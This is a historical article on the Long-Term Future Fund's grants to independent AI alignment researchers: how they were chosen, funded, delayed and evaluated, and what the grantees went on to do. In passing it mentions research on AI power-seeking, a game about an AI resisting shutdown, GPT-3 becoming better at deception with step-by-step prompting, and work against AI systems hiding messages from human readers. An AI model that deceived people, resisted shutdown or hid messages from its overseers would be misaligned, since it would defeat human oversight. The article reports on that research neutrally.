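# Long-Term Future Fund stipends for independent alignment researchers, 2019 to 2023

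## How the fund came to pay individual researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, above all the risk from advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of EA Funds, a set of charitable funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Donors contribute the money, and a handful of mostly part-time fund managers choose the grants. Between 2019 and 2023, the fund became known for the unusual practice of paying individuals to study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, or to do research on it with no employer or university directing the work.

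In 2019 there were few jobs for newcomers to alignment. The main employers were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, a few university groups, and small safety teams at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. Anyone else could start a PhD, live on savings or do research in the evenings. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, argued that years of scarce funding had also kept salaries low for people already in the field, so a researcher whose job did not work out soon had to worry about rent instead of what to try next.

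Paying individual researchers directly was a change for the fund. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, and gave mostly to established organisations, which a large foundation could find without help. In July 2018, users of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, raised concerns about the fund. Later that year a team of five took over: Habryka, Matt Fallshaw, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. All were volunteers with other work, and according to Habryka, CEA had picked them because their professional networks did not overlap. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. The new team looked for projects too small, too new or too odd for a big foundation, and on its web page the fund discouraged donations from people who preferred established organisations.

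### The April 2019 round

Applications for the team's first large round had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived, and the managers reopened them for two more weeks. Habryka expected the fund to receive about $1.6 million a year, so the gift equaled more than five months of expected donations. The fund received almost 100 applications. After voting independently and discussing the applications, the managers recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150.

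CEA, which held the money and checked each grant, paid 21 of the recommended grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's official payout report, *April 2019* (2019), gives the total as $875,150, and the managers explained why this was $48,000 less than they had recommended. Lauren Lee had asked for $20,000 to work on burnout among people in the movement. Her first application did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and CEA thought a revised version fell outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor funded her project instead. Mikhail Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give books to mathematics olympiad winners, and CEA was still undecided when a private donor funded the project.

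Stipends for alignment work were a small part of the round. Three organisations (MIRI, the research nonprofit Ought and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning) received a total of $250,000, and much of the rest went to forecasting, biosecurity and community projects. Five grants, worth $130,000 or 15% of the money, paid individuals for their own study or research in technical AI safety. Three of these supported independent research, one supported a PhD student and one funded a period of study. Including strategy work would add a sixth grant, $30,000 to Tegan McCaslin for independent work on AI forecasting and strategy.

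Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 for upskilling, meaning study in preparation for safety work, before starting a PhD in machine learning. His plan included working through standard textbooks, writing well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch and joining a safety reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Habryka wrote that this was probably the grant he felt least confident about, since he did not know Lummis well and had not had time to follow up the generally positive reviews he had heard. He recommended it anyway because it was the smallest grant in the round and seemed unlikely to do harm. He also thought that a student on a conventional academic path could easily end up making AI more capable, which he considered harmful, unless somebody paid for time to think about safety first.

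Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student who supported himself by teaching, received $30,000 to spend more of his time on alignment. He had devised a measure of how much an AI agent changes its surroundings, meant to limit side effects. Habryka doubted that work on such measures would solve the core problems, and he asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of that work. But he liked that Turner had read mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, and that he had asked for criticism early. Habryka also deferred to researchers he trusted who were excited by the work, and said that without them he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

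Zhu's three grants were more speculative. Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo each received $30,000 for "deconfusion" research, which tries to make muddled concepts clear enough to reason with. Kunapuli drew on biology and the study of complex systems to better understand robustness, asking how an ecosystem survives constant mutations. Srinivasan wanted a theory that would let researchers prove what an AI system can and cannot represent internally. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can represent positions on a board but nothing as complex as a plan to seize power. Girardo looked for the basic building blocks of hierarchical abstraction, using tools from category theory and differential geometry.

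Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for funding all three: the direction was promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the applicant. He added that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work. They knew the subject but were hardly independent, since MIRI received $50,000 in the same round and one of its researchers had recommended Girardo. The write-ups include no test that a donor could use to tell whether the research had succeeded.

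### The dispute on the EA Forum

Habryka published the recommendations on the forum with pages of reasoning about his choices, including his doubts. The post drew over 240 comments. Many readers praised the candour, and others went through the list grant by grant.

The olympiad books drew the longest argument. They were copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction meant to teach scientific thinking, and Yagudin had budgeted up to $43 a set for about 650 students. One critic said the grant lacked the evidence and careful analysis that effective altruists promise. Habryka answered that grantmakers should fund whatever they expect to do the most good, even if their evidence is hard to communicate, and should then explain their reasoning and look for counterarguments. The stipends rested on the same principle, as no outsider could have verified, for example,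 that Girardo's conversation was instructive.

Other complaints were about people being paid to be part of the community. In the discussion under Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), one commenter called the grant to Lee a sinecure and was also sceptical of Kunapuli's research. Another said it could be worth backing promising new people, as many of Zhu's grants did, but that someone with two years in the sector ought to have more to show.

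The most lasting objection was about access. Habryka had said that some plans looked good but that he could not assess the applicant without time he did not have, which probably explained why the grants leaned towards people the managers already knew something about. Several readers found this alarming. He replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote up, and that he relied on a recommendation from someone he trusted or a record of good judgement in public discussion. Judging a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, often ten, and without that work he expected the average grant to do net harm. For 100 applicants this meant 250 to 500 hours, or a full-time month for two or three of the five volunteers. A critic thought it reasonable for two people to work full time for a month to give away nearly a million dollars. That is hard to dispute, but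 Habryka also had a fair point when he answered that few people had the judgement for the job and that most of those who did were running something else.

One commenter repeated a complaint that grantmakers should recuse themselves when a friend applies, but did not know which grant had prompted it. The clearest case of a grantmaker recommending a friend was the grant to Srinivasan. Zhu, who recommended him, disclosed in the write-up that the two had co-founded a software company, with Srinivasan as chief technology officer. Readers could therefore discount Zhu's praise, but they had no second opinion to consult.

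By the next round the managers had something closer to a procedure, which Habryka described in reply to a reader. A manager with a tie to an applicant noted it in the shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto any grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes $23,000 for Stag Lynn to spend a year "leveling up" technical skills. Zhu again recommended the grant and again had a personal connection to the applicant, but this time Habryka wrote a separate assessment. He also said CEA was drafting stricter rules, mainly about managers recommending grants to their own organisations.

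The fund's defenders made two main arguments. The first was that if a manager who explains 14 decisions at length has to defend each of them against rude strangers, the next manager will explain less. The second came from a commenter who calculated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, were grants that neither individual donors nor a large foundation would have found. That estimate is too high because it treats every grant outside the three organisations as one that nobody else would have made, but private donors ended up paying for two of the 20. Still, nobody in the discussion named another funder that was looking for people like Kunapuli or Lummis.

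A reader of the August 2019 grant list noticed that most of the people funded for independent safety research had little or no presence online, while the promising amateurs he knew from LessWrong were missing. Habryka said he would have been glad to fund such people, but few had applied, and some of the grantees had come through Zhu's networking. One of the amateurs replied that he had applied only once, half-heartedly, and had no references because he knew hardly anyone in the research community. The fund therefore started with people its managers or their contacts could find, and it left out some who were doing alignment work publicly.

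### Growth, 2020 to 2023

The fund soon began making grants for study regularly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) covers $488,350 for 13 grantees, including $40,000 to Tushant Jha for research on alignment and long-term strategy and for upskilling and a career transition into that work. The fund still took applications in rounds, with deadlines in June and October 2019 and in January and June 2020. Under Asya Bergal, who became chair in the winter of 2020 to 2021, it moved to rolling applications, so people could apply at any time instead of waiting for the next round.

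The fund's spending grew with demand. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records 27 grants worth $1,650,795 since the previous November, more than the fund had spent in all of 2020. Bergal's team expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021 and had applied to another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for $1 million to $1.5 million to cover the shortfall.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount | Average grant |
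|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | almost 100 | 21 | $875,150 | about $41,700 |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | about $34,600 |

(The fund's 2021 report puts spending in 2020 slightly higher, at $1.4 million.) Applications roughly quadrupled between the last two rows while grants rose almost eightfold, so the share of applications funded rose from about one in six to three in ten. The fund grew by funding many more people, while the average grant shrank a little and was about a modest year's salary.

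These totals cover all of the fund's causes, including biosecurity, forecasting and community projects, and both organisations and individuals. The number of alignment stipends that year was therefore at most 263, and probably well below that.

### Other ways into the field

The fund gave grantees money but left them to find guidance and collaborators themselves. Other ways into alignment research provided one or both. PhD students had supervisors, and new employees at laboratories had managers and colleagues. AI Safety Camp had aspiring researchers work together on a project, and MATS, which began as SERI MATS, paired junior researchers with experienced mentors for some weeks or months. There were also cheaper ways to support someone's work. The EA Hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in northern England, housed people working on effective altruism projects for about $7,500 a year each, a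 quarter of what Zhu's grantees received.

Many people combined a stipend with one of these routes. Lummis's stipend paid for study before a PhD, and Turner's paid for research time during one. The fund also supported the programmes, giving $25,000 to AI Safety Camp in April 2019 and later $316,000 to MATS, about nine times the average grant in 2022 to 2023. The fund more often paid for people's time between posts or programmes, so calling it the "main entry route" overstates its role.

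MATS made that role larger. Its scholars finished after a few months with a half-built project and often no job offer, and many then applied to the fund for a stipend to carry on. The fund was in effect paying for the training and then for the trainees. Applicants from MATS had a mentor who had watched them work. The mentor's opinion was better evidence than an interview and took the fund far less than ten hours to get, an advantage the managers of 2019 did not have. Demand for stipends also came to depend on the size of the programme, because every larger cohort meant more applicants a few months later, whether or not employers had created more jobs.

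### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 money looked plentiful. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had started a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund. Beckstead, the LTFF's first manager, led it, and it funded many of the same causes as the LTFF. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund's staff resigned. People who had been counting on its grants had to look elsewhere, and the LTFF was an obvious place to apply.

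The fund was short of money in 2023. Applications stayed at the level of the boom years but donations did not keep up, and the managers raised the funding bar, the average score an application must exceed. By August 2023 EA Funds had arranged for Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, to match donations, while the two organisations became more separate. The fund had been exposed to swings in donations from the beginning. In April 2019 one unexpected gift equalled four-fifths of the total paid out in that round. Stipend holders hoping for renewal depended on gifts that neither they nor the managers could control.

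## How an application became a stipend

Demand grew quickly after the move to rolling applications. *April 2023*, the payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, records an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). As chair, Bergal assigned each application to one fund manager, who investigated and scored it. If the score was high enough, the manager proposed a sum, which Bergal and Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, reviewed.

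### Scores and the funding bar

The assigned manager weighed a grant's likely benefits against its drawbacks and cost, and scored it from -5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved an application if the average score exceeded the funding bar, which was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. These figures come from an August 2023 post in which Linchuan Zhang and Parikh told the fund's donors what further donations would probably pay for.

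If three managers give an application 3.5, 2.5 and 2.2, the average is 2.73. That would have earned a stipend in October 2022 or spring 2023, but not in August 2023. The outcome also depends on who scores the application. The first manager's 3.5 alone would have cleared the bar on all three dates, while the third manager's 2.2 alone would have failed at any time after November 2022.

Zhang and Parikh admitted that the scores were imprecise except near the bar. Managers mostly estimated how likely a grant was to reach the bar, not how much good each dollar would do, so a 4.5 was not reliably better than a 3.8. This saves time when the only decision is yes or no, but it causes trouble when the bar moves, because managers gave their older scores with a different bar in mind. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they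 had made earlier that year. They said this assumed consistent ratings, so the figure is best treated as rough.

The fund's policy was to smooth spending over months but not over years, so its bar for grants was lower in years when donors gave more. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July, or about one month's grants. It put on hold roughly the lowest 40% of the grants that had cleared the bar. To show donors how funding affected the bar, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and blended real ones into fictional examples. The stipends in the table are among those that would newly qualify at each level of funding.

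| Money for six months | Funding bar | Example of a stipend that would newly qualify |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety, $7,500 |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent machine learning graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, $75,000 |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of theoretical research for a computer science PhD whose earlier upskilling grant had no substantial results, $85,000 |
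| $10 million | lower than ever before | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research, $40,000 |

Zhang also described the fund's borderline applicants. They were typically in the last years of an undergraduate degree, or had just finished one, at an Ivy League or comparable university. Some wanted six to twelve months of funding for a project that excited their mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, but not the fund's managers and advisers. Others wanted to take an introductory AI safety course, or to read until they had a view on which catastrophic risks were most pressing. They had been to effective altruism groups or conferences and seemed more capable than average, but nothing about them was exceptional. More dedication, a longer record or signs of unusual talent would have raised Zhang's opinion of them, and evidence of deceit or recklessness would have lowered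 it.

He thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. So the November 2022 rise shut out the typical ambitious beginner, for whom an upskilling grant might seem designed. Excluding applications the fund rejected without a full evaluation, the acceptance rate also fell, from 50.0% between January 2022 and April 2023 to 23.7% over the next eleven months (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024).

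### Seventy per cent of industry pay

When a manager wanted to fund someone, they usually started with 70% of what that person could earn for similar work in industry in the place where they planned to live. The manager then compared this figure with the applicant's request. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered adjusting the amount based on the applicant's record and other circumstances, and was more willing to lower a high request than to raise a low one.

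For example, someone who could earn $150,000 a year in industry would have a benchmark of $105,000, or $52,500 for six months. The fund would probably leave a request for $50,000 unchanged and reduce one for $75,000, the full industry rate. An applicant who asked for $30,000 might well get only that amount, so people who knew the rule had an advantage over those who guessed.

Parikh, who wrote the payout report's appendix on stipends, gave two reasons for paying this much. Many grantees could work in technology or finance, and some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company, so low stipends would push some of them into those jobs. He also wanted people to be able to change careers without a huge sacrifice. The 30% discount saved money and discouraged what he called "grifters". Habryka, who used the same rule, worried about people who would apply because they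 expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress.

A stipend was also worth less than a salary of the same size. The fund provided no health insurance, office or operations support, and grantees had less financial security than employees, though often more flexibility. Grantees often spent part of the money on work expenses. Habryka thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. By that estimate, the $105,000 stipend equaled a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, little more than half the industry pay in the example.

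The local-pay rule produced very different sums for similar periods. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research, during which he also planned to start a group in Buenos Aires. An anonymous grantee received $65,000 for six months of working through a machine learning curriculum and doing a project. Stipends for PhD students were harder to set, because 70% of industry pay was far above what universities paid. A manager explained in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023) that paying students the usual rate would break with academic norms and attract attention, while paying them the academic rate would give them less than other grantees whose work might be less valuable. The managers disagreed about which principle should take priority.

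### The grants to Alexander Turner

The fund continued to support Alexander Turner, whose 2019 grant Habryka had recommended despite doubting the research. It gave him $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI systems would seek power, $30,000 in 2021 to formalise the problem of avoiding side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to top up a research fellowship. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led. The team worked on steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. By the April 2023 payout report, the fund had also approved, but not yet paid, a $220,000 stipend for another year of his research. If the 70% rule alone had set that figure, it would imply an industry salary of about $314,000.

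Part of the new stipend was for work on shard theory, which holds that training leaves an AI system with many partial values that become active in different situations. Habryka was not very excited by shard theory or by Turner's earlier attempts to formalise power-seeking, and said that he disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's career. He still thought these grants were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

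Habryka argued that Turner did high-quality work within the directions he chose and produced more insight than Habryka had expected from them. A funder who pays only for research he already believes in will rarely find out that he is wrong. Habryka therefore wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly mistaken, even ahead of work whose value he felt sure of. He still thought the power-seeking papers were so formal that readers overestimated the strength of their results, which Turner also seemed to regret. By contrast, Habryka saw steering vectors as an obvious thing to try, and he wanted many more people trying such things.

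This is a good reason for a fund manager to back people whose research agendas he would not have chosen, but he then has to follow the work closely enough to notice when it is better than he predicted. Habryka said he had no space to explain in detail how Turner had changed his mind. He had much less evidence about Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician to whom the fund gave $100,000 over two years. He had engaged little with her main research programme and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on good references and on the understanding she showed in other discussions.

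### Part-time managers and slow answers

Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week for the fund, according to Bergal's account of her years as chair, *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023). Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. One manager estimated the fund's whole staff at about 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 2,000 hours a year each, that would be 3,000 hours. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, so each would get about three and a half hours, before subtracting time for fundraising and administration. In 2019, Habryka thought that judging a stranger properly took at least five extra hours.

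To save time, one manager evaluated each application by default and Bergal checked the result. In the September 2023 question-and-answer thread, one manager said that two or three people usually rated each application, while another said that a single manager plus a check by the chair handled the vast majority. The answers are compatible if the first manager counted the chair. Large grants and borderline ones tended to get more readers. But the managers had mostly stopped having the long arguments of the early rounds, and Bergal wrote that the fund had turned from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Almost every application also had to wait for Bergal, who had another job at Open Philanthropy.

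The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean across the fund's whole history was 54 days, although Bergal called that number very unstable. The gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited for months. One of them wrote in the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) that they had applied at the end of April and sent two emails over four months without an answer. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. Another commenter knew of an applicant who had never heard that the fund was putting grants on hold.

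In the September thread, a critic pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. He wrote that if the fund could not manage the basics, donors who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should perhaps look elsewhere. Zhang called the criticism "very fair". Parikh agreed that the fund should be faster and set more accurate expectations, but he doubted that other funders in the movement were any quicker. He said that the fund's mostly part-time managers had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in 16 months while dealing with the aftermath of FTX. A commenter with experience of charity fundraising guessed that even a two-month wait was shorter than at 80% of institutional funders.

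That comparison does little to defend the fund, because an organisation waiting for a foundation usually has other income, whereas someone waiting for a stipend may be deciding whether to leave a job or sign a lease. A slow answer also interrupted the work of MATS scholars with half-finished projects. Another manager blamed the delays on a fivefold rise in applications over one or two years, but the critic replied, more convincingly, that this was long enough to adapt.

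Bergal tried to hire, but people with technical knowledge of alignment usually preferred to do research, and she was not convinced that they should stop to read applications. When she took on people she considered weaker, they sometimes recommended rejecting grants that she thought very good, or missed serious problems. She then felt she had to read the full applications herself, which slowed everything down further. When a reader asked why the FTX Future Fund and Manifund, a newer funding platform, had found part-time grantmakers so easily, Bergal answered that those grantmakers could choose projects that excited them, in their own time, while her managers had to work through a queue.

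### Known and unknown applicants

Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, thought the shortage of time had also affected who got funded. In a comment on Bergal's post, she said that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew of were much more likely to get funding. She said the fund found it easy to support effective altruists and rationalists (people from the community around LessWrong), but was much less likely to spot a promising outsider. She had left because of other duties after the collapse of FTX, and did not return, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision". She suggested hiring people with more time and less expertise, and giving them more training and support.

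Readers had complained about personal ties in 2019, but Kagan had made these decisions herself and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The fund's own figures are consistent with her account. The fund briefly reviewed about 200 applications and found that 50% to 60% of applicants had heard of it through the effective altruism community, and another 10% to 15% through programmes such as MATS. These figures cover only who applied, so they cannot show whether managers favoured people they knew, but they suggest that an open application form did not by itself bring in many outsiders. One manager said the fund had supported few projects by people from developing countries because it received few relevant applications from them.

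In August 2026 the managers stepped back and closed the fund, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team, close to the staffing Kagan had wanted.

A manager conceded in the September thread that the fund rarely gave feedback to applicants it rejected and gave only limited feedback to those it accepted. A rejected beginner could not tell whether the plan was poor or the fund had run short of money that month. Successful applicants also had no employer to comment on their work.

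### Giving What We Can's evaluation

In November 2023, Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate and advises them where to give, published the closest thing to an outside audit of the fund. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* found that the fund had high-quality applicants and "a good basic process" for choosing among them, but that managers needed to record more and better reasoning for their decisions and the fund needed to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with the growth in applications. Giving What We Can named the fund a top-rated option for donors and planned to give it half the budget of its own new fund for reducing catastrophic risks.

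The other half was to go to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Michael Townsend (2023) compared the two funds in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* and wrote that the LTFF had more room to improve its processes. It made many more grants, mostly smaller ones, and spent less time on each. But its money was more likely to reach projects that nobody else would have funded. Townsend could not say which fund did more good with an extra dollar.

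"Top-rated" was a more modest judgement than it sounds. Giving What We Can recommended the fund partly because it knew of no clearly better option for donors worried about catastrophic risks, and it had not yet examined all the alternatives. It spent about ten researcher-days on average on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and its researchers had no deep expertise in the field. It and EA Funds were also both part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Its criticism of the fund's record-keeping therefore deserves more weight than its praise, especially since thin records make it hard for anyone to check whether the managers chose well.

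## What became of the people who were funded

The fund published its reasons for making grants but rarely their results. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), a review by the researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere, covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that no large donor had already done such a review. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, mostly without contacting anyone. He then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. He left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

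| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Excluding the six grants on which Sempere found very little, the figure is 11 of 17, or 65%. Weighted by money, the success rate for all 23 is about 40%, because those six grants averaged $48,000 and the others $30,000. Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he found no results from it, but when he followed up on some grants he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The true rate by number of grants was therefore probably above 48%, if his other ratings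 were right.

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which funders back many risky projects and expect a few large successes to justify the rest. One reader thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The ratings don't show who is right, because a grant that slightly exceeded modest hopes gets the same label as one that changed a field. Sempere agreed that he would have liked more categories.

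The review also covers many grants that were not for alignment research. Few of the April 2019 grants were stipends for alignment work, and Sempere counted only one upskilling grant in the whole set. He published only two of his individual assessments. One was of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about alignment and whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other was of a community centre in Moscow, which received $50,000 and, according to its organiser, survived because of the grant.

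Sempere reported that most individuals with a research direction had visibly done well, and that those who had not seemed to have vaguer plans. He admitted he might be calling plans vague because they had failed. People who had already done the kind of work they were asking to be paid for did significantly better than the rest. Sempere showed the full version of his review to some of the fund's managers but did not publish it, since a negative public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the review was wrong.

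### Upskilling grants

In 2023 a reader of the EA Forum asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in the field several years later. Caleb Parikh replied that the fund had little long-term data because it had made such grants for only one or two years. After another reader pointed to Orpheus Lummis's 2019 grant, Parikh clarified that the fund had not been making upskilling grants in large numbers for long. He believed that recipients often moved into useful work soon after their grants, and said that some "lightweight" internal checks supported this. He hoped to share more concrete data within a few months, and said the fund wanted outside evaluators to do most of the evaluation to reduce bias.

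The fund seems never to have published that evaluation. In 2024 one of its grantmakers said the fund had commissioned some retrospective work and been unhappy with the results, and that better evaluation should be a priority for the next six months. He did not say whether the work was poor or inconclusive. The fund closed two years later, and Parikh's impression remains the closest thing to an official finding on upskilling grants.

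### Jay Bailey's two grants

Jay Bailey, an Australian software engineer, wrote an unusually detailed account of his grant in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. He had three and a half years of experience, including 18 months at Amazon, and was halfway through an online machine learning course. In his application he gave the fund three figures, equal to 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor earnings. The fund chose 75%, close to its usual benchmark, and added money for tutoring and computing. Bergal and colleagues list the June 2022 grant at $79,120.

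Bailey intended to learn the mathematics first, but decided to learn it alongside programming on the advice of AI Safety Support, a charity that helped him plan his studies and administer the money, and of people at the laboratories where he hoped to work. He had planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, ranging from 15 to 30. In five months he reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms, built a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch and worked through about three-quarters of a machine learning bootcamp's curriculum. He had left part of his plan open, which let him switch from reinforcement learning to language models when he saw where the field was going. He thought he would probably not have got into MATS otherwise.

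Bailey did not get much done at MATS, as he explained in a sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. His mentor's projects were not ready when the scholars arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another scholar found in a day or two that asking GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deception, but the mentor asked them not to publish. Bailey also spent time on mathematics, his weak point, when he could have been using his engineering skills.

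Bailey then decided to work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. The fund paid $50,000 through AI Safety Support for him to spend six months on another researcher's project. By the time the project started, he had failed a two-week trial for a second stay at MATS, which convinced him that he was unsuited to this research. He helped by doing the engineering jobs his collaborator had put off. At the end of 2023 the British government's AI taskforce hired him to work on evaluations, which test what AI models can do. His MATS alumni profile, *Jay Bailey*, describes him as a former employee of what became the UK's AI Security Institute and lists him at Arcadia Impact. He later wrote in *Jay Bailey's Shortform* that he would very likely join the new Australian AI Safety Institute once he had security clearance.

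The fund spent $129,120 on Bailey, a capable engineer who ended up working on AI safety for a government. That fits Parikh's belief, although it took about 18 months and the second grant paid for research that Bailey was not good at. A reviewer looking at that grant alone might well have rated it below expectations. Bailey wrote that the first grant had saved him a lot of time, but he had already been studying in the evenings, and the taskforce hired him partly for his skills from industry.

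### Sparse autoencoders

The best-known research to come out of these stipends addresses a basic problem in interpretability, which is that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so studying neurons one by one explains little. One hypothesis is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild the model's internal activity from a large collection of such directions, using only a few at a time. If this works, many of the directions will match something a person can recognise.

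*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has five authors, three of whom received money from the fund: Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Smith, who is listed on the paper as Logan Riggs. MATS, where Cunningham was a fellow, reports 1,062 citations for the paper.

The fund's early stipends to Cunningham and Smith, who co-wrote this paper, were for other subjects. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 to work on preventing AI systems from hiding messages in representations meant to be readable by people. Smith received $40,000 in January 2022 to build language model tools for alignment researchers, and another $40,000 that September for work on shard theory. In October 2023, the month after the paper came out, the fund granted $83,852 for interpretability, with $40,000 going to Smith, $35,923 to Cunningham and $7,929 to Ewart. Cunningham's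 grant was partly for drafting a paper, so he had probably applied before this one was finished. The earlier stipends kept Cunningham and Smith in the field while they changed subject, much as Bailey's first grant did for him.

Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up Smith's grant for the fund, considered the work on sparse autoencoders, by Anthropic and by independent researchers, among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. He is not an expert on interpretability, and his write-up appears under the stated purpose of Smith's January 2022 grant, which was for language model tools. Zhang and colleagues also published an objection from a senior figure in the field who had read a draft. This person thought similar research that Anthropic published at about the same time was much more valuable, because its evidence was strong enough for others to build on, while the independent work had settled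 little. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming. Many researchers have cited the independent paper, but the citations do not show how much later work would have gone differently without it.

Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Cunningham is at least one, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) lists him as an author of a note on techniques for this kind of training. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes the method, sparse autoencoders, as a valuable tool. The fund became stricter about interpretability applications because other funders and employers had entered the field, partly thanks to its own grantees' results.

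### A failed project and a departure

Failures are harder to trace. The most public one was a grant for a video game, not a research stipend. In July 2022 the fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the worry that an AI system may have reason to prevent people from switching it off. According to *Review of past grants*, a forum user searched for the game almost two years later and found no mention of it online. The same user claimed to have found many worse cases, including independent researchers whose proposals had led to no published papers, but did not list them.

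Oliver Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, replied in the discussion of *Review of past grants* that the lack of output made the grant bad in retrospect. He called this the default outcome for early-stage entrepreneurial projects and said he had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful. Another grantmaker believed the developer had put in the promised hours, and said that in his experience people with failed projects were more often overworked than idle. He added that grantees send the fund a progress report every six months, so the fund had a record of what its stipend holders said they had done, including those who left no trace online. It could have published a summary without naming anyone.

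In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), the software developer Richard Möhn described the four years he spent trying to become an alignment researcher before he left the field. The researcher Paul Christiano helped him get nine months of funding in 2019. After that, the LTFF and a similar fund both rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on during the camp. For family reasons, he did not want to move to a research hub, and he thought he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field.

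Möhn's story shows that a rejection could end somebody's attempt, which must be true for the fund's grants to matter. It is not evidence that a stipend failed, because he was an applicant and not a grantee. The managers may still have been right to reject him. He blamed only himself and urged his readers to stay.

### MATS alumni

The fund never published data on what its grantees went on to do, but MATS collected such data on its own participants. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and received 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of those who answered, 49% were employed or interning in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently. About two-thirds had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post.

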